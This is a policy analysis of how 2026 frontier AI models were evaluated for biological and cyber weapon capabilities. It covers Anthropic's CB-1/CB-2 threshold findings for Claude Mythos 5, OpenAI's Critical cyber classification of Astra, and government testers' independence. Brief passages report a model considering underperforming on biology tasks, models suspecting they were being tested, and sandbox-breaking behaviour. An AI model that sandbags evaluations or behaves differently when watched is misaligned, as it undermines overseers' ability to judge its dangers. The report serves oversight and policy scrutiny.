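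However, such a test can start only after the model has been released to everyone, when it can no longer be recalled. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects the ability seen in Zero Energy to reach downloadable models during 2027, which would soon make this limitation matter more for cyberattacks. An institute that wants its result to affect the release of a downloadable model still needs the developer to cooperate beforehand.

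### Independence without published results

Unlike many private evaluators, a government institute has no contract to lose if its findings embarrass a developer. It may still soften a report for fear of losing access to the developer's next model. It may also face political pressure, because a government that wants its AI companies to succeed may prefer reassuring results.

CAISI's recent history illustrates that concern. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been standing in since. In October CNA reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. ABC News reported in November that the administration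 had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. These are reasonable arguments for better management, and a centre with $10 million a year could use more money. But the critics' argument is stronger while the centre publishes nothing, because nobody outside the government could tell if a finding had been changed.

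Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and developers will not share unreleased models with an institute that reveals their trade secrets. But neither reason justifies withholding everything. CAISI could publish basic facts about its tests of released models without helping anyone build a weapon. These include each model's name, how many days it had for testing, whether it could train the model further, and whether its results were consistent with the developer's finding.

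UK AISI already publishes details of its cyberattack tests, including the token budgets, the number of attempts and its own mistakes, such as a misconfigured router. Outsiders can use those details to judge how much weight a model's failure deserves. They learn little when a developer states in a launch announcement that CAISI tested the model. Some readers will take that statement as an endorsement, even if CAISI had three days for testing and told the developer that it disagreed.

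## Anthropic's and OpenAI's threshold decisions in 2026

Government testers cannot stop a release, so the developer decides whether its model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI handled uncertainty about this differently in 2026. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, although it considered the model close. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its framework, and tightened its safeguards before settling the question.

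### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it will respond to them. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. But Anthropic uses the same weapons thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

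The definitions appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team would then no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

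Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public and gave Mythos only to vetted partners. Anthropic put the model in CB-1 as a precaution, because it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed that threshold and there was no compelling evidence that it hadn't. Fable therefore has filters against the kind of misuse that CB-1 covers.

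A precautionary classification protects people only while the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off logging. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and the company found no clear malicious use. During most of those 11 months, Anthropic could have told a regulator in good faith that it applied the stronger safeguards, even though they were not running for about 50,000 contractors.

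### The tests for CB-2

Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, with outside help. The consultancy Deloitte had biological defence specialists probe the model, Frontier Design ran a planning exercise, and Dyno Therapeutics supplied two tests based on unpublished biological data. SecureBio and others had helped build the older tests for CB-1. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

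| Test | Relevant threshold | Mythos 5's result | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.77 and 0.91 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.56 | Experts' average of 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | CB-1 | Viable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens | All 10, for "low concern" |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | The 75th percentile, then the best person |
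| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Best of the models tested | A specialised protein model |
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Both | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | None |
| Planning a catastrophic attack | CB-2 | No plan from five teams was free of critical gaps | None |

The two Dyno tests (RNA sequences and virus shells) can no longer support a finding of inability. Anthropic considers success on them necessary but not sufficient for the more advanced design work that concerns it, so failure would be good evidence that a model was below CB-2. Mythos 5 did well on both, which left Anthropic to rely on exercises with people.

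One of those exercises produced the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat every pair that had one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

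Six pairs are too few to establish how much the model helped. If the model had made generalists and specialists equal, generalists would take the top two places by chance 20% of the time. The result is striking only if specialists normally have a large advantage. They probably do in their own field, but Anthropic describes no pairs that worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure that advantage.

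Anthropic concluded that two weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it did not account for how errors accumulate over a long project.

Some doubts remain about that conclusion. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The version without refusal training considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference. The company also expects better prompts and supporting software to fix some of the model's other weaknesses, such as invented citations, so its testers had probably not drawn out the model's full ability.

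One of Anthropic's supporting arguments is weak. The company notes that getting the best scientific work from a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts, and that performance falls quickly without them. This eases concern about amateurs, but CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire the same kinds of people who took part in the planning exercise.

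### Significant help below the threshold

Anthropic wrote in the same system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with the CB-2 finding because the threshold depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, not on how much it helps a team that already has one.

Suppose ten well-funded groups want to develop a novel weapon, but only two can recruit the specialist they need. Each of those two has a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.2. A model that doubles their chances raises the expected number to 0.4, while a model that replaces the specialist gives all ten groups a 10% chance and raises it to 1. Replacing the specialist is more dangerous in this example, which is a good reason to give it a separate threshold, but the model that falls short of that threshold still doubles the risk.

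Anthropic acted on that lesser danger too, adding filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Ordinary users therefore faced stricter safeguards than usual despite the CB-2 finding.

The finding matters more for security against theft. Anthropic kept its existing security controls, although it believed that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It argued that states did not seem to be prioritising such attempts. Keeping the same controls would have been much harder to justify if Anthropic had found that the model crossed CB-2.

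### A narrower definition

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. According to the iXBT article, the earlier threshold covered models that "significantly help" attackers. If the article reports the old wording accurately, Anthropic came very close to saying, in its June description of Mythos 5, that the model had crossed the old threshold.

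The old phrase could have covered almost any useful tool, since even a search engine can significantly help a scientist. The new definition improves on this by naming a specific barrier, so testers can check whether the model removes it. But a company that narrows a threshold as its models approach it should explain what it already knew about the next model when it made the change. The June system card uses the new definition, so Anthropic had adopted it by the time it published the finding.

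### Later models and outside criticism

Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about several other models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its system card on a new exercise in which one scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found the model to be below CB-2.

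Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but describes the method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic should state that number in advance. If graders estimate 30 days for the next model and 60 for the one after, there is no way to tell from these results which figure would be too high. The June estimates can't be used for comparison because they came from a different task. Nobody can calculate a safety margin without a stated limit.

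MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic for relying on labour-intensive tests. It notes that the most recent automated CB-2 test it knows of dates from May, and it wants third-party tests and independent assessment of the evidence. Automated tests would make it easier to compare models, but they would need to measure originality and judgment, the two abilities the finding now depends on.

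A threshold with a number is easier to dispute. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, partly on the grounds that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. His objection is not conclusive, because the estimate concerned a different internal model and Anthropic had updated the threshold by August. But he could compare the company's claim with an outside measurement, which is hard to do for CB-2.

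Anthropic has made its biology filters less restrictive. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may be true if the old filters mostly stopped harmless questions, but the drop in blocked requests doesn't show that the safeguards are equally robust. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict their behaviour in real use from tests.

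### A trial with novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

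The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to finish the task, since about 95% of those who used them failed. It also supports Anthropic's argument that real work lags behind test scores. A developer could reasonably cite it against a claim that those older models had made laboratory skill unnecessary.

The trial provides little support for an inability finding about Mythos 5 or its successors, which are newer and much more capable. It also bears more on CB-1 than on CB-2, because it tested novices, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that may already include experts. Even for CB-1, the wide uncertainty is a reason to keep the precautionary classification. A similar trial with a 2026 model and several hundred participants would be much more useful than another written test, although the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results came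 out.

### OpenAI and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, where the cyber levels include High and, above it, Critical. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) notes that OpenAI had classified its earlier systems at High, including GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had placed there as a precaution.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days.

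On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to believe Astra met the threshold. It meant that Astra, when suitably equipped, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The August announcement changed what the company had to prove. If a developer applies stronger safeguards only after showing that a model is above a threshold, uncertainty leads to weaker safeguards. The opposite happens if it applies stronger safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. For example, the previous section calculated a 29% chance that a model has a dangerous ability after it fails a short test. That model would get ordinary safeguards under the first rule and stronger ones under the second.

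If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent the 25 days between the two announcements under safeguards meant for a less capable model. This mattered because the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that a model that can break into well-protected systems can do so from the developer's own computers. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in that attack.

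On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and said it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Axios reported that OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers when it released the model in September. UK AISI's later tests of Astra supported the classification.

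A developer could say "cannot rule out" about any model, because no test can completely exclude a dangerous ability. Taken literally, the phrase would put every model at the highest level. A developer could also use a precautionary classification to avoid the harder work of finding out what its model can do. OpenAI avoided both problems with Astra. It had specific results that raised the possibility of a dangerous ability, and it continued testing until it could replace the precaution with a finding. The precaution also had a downside for OpenAI, since it delayed training.

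Anthropic would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as above CB-2 if it had followed the same approach. It considered the model near the threshold, called its judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic compromised by adding new safeguards to the model without classifying it as above CB-2. The safeguards protected the public from most misuse at first, but Anthropic was freer to relax the filters later because it had never found that the model needed them.

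### The CB-2 finding under the rules

The EU Code would require Anthropic to give the AI Office information beyond the system card: a measurable tier, a justified safety margin, the conditions under which the finding would fail, and random samples from the relevant tests. The published finding would probably satisfy SB 53 if Anthropic followed its own framework, because Anthropic may define CB-2 itself and disclosed its main doubts. The European Commission could object to the evidence or the conclusion and test the model itself. California's Attorney General could challenge a misleading statement or a failure to follow the framework. Critics such as MCNAIR and Mowshowitz can only publish their objections or send them to officials.
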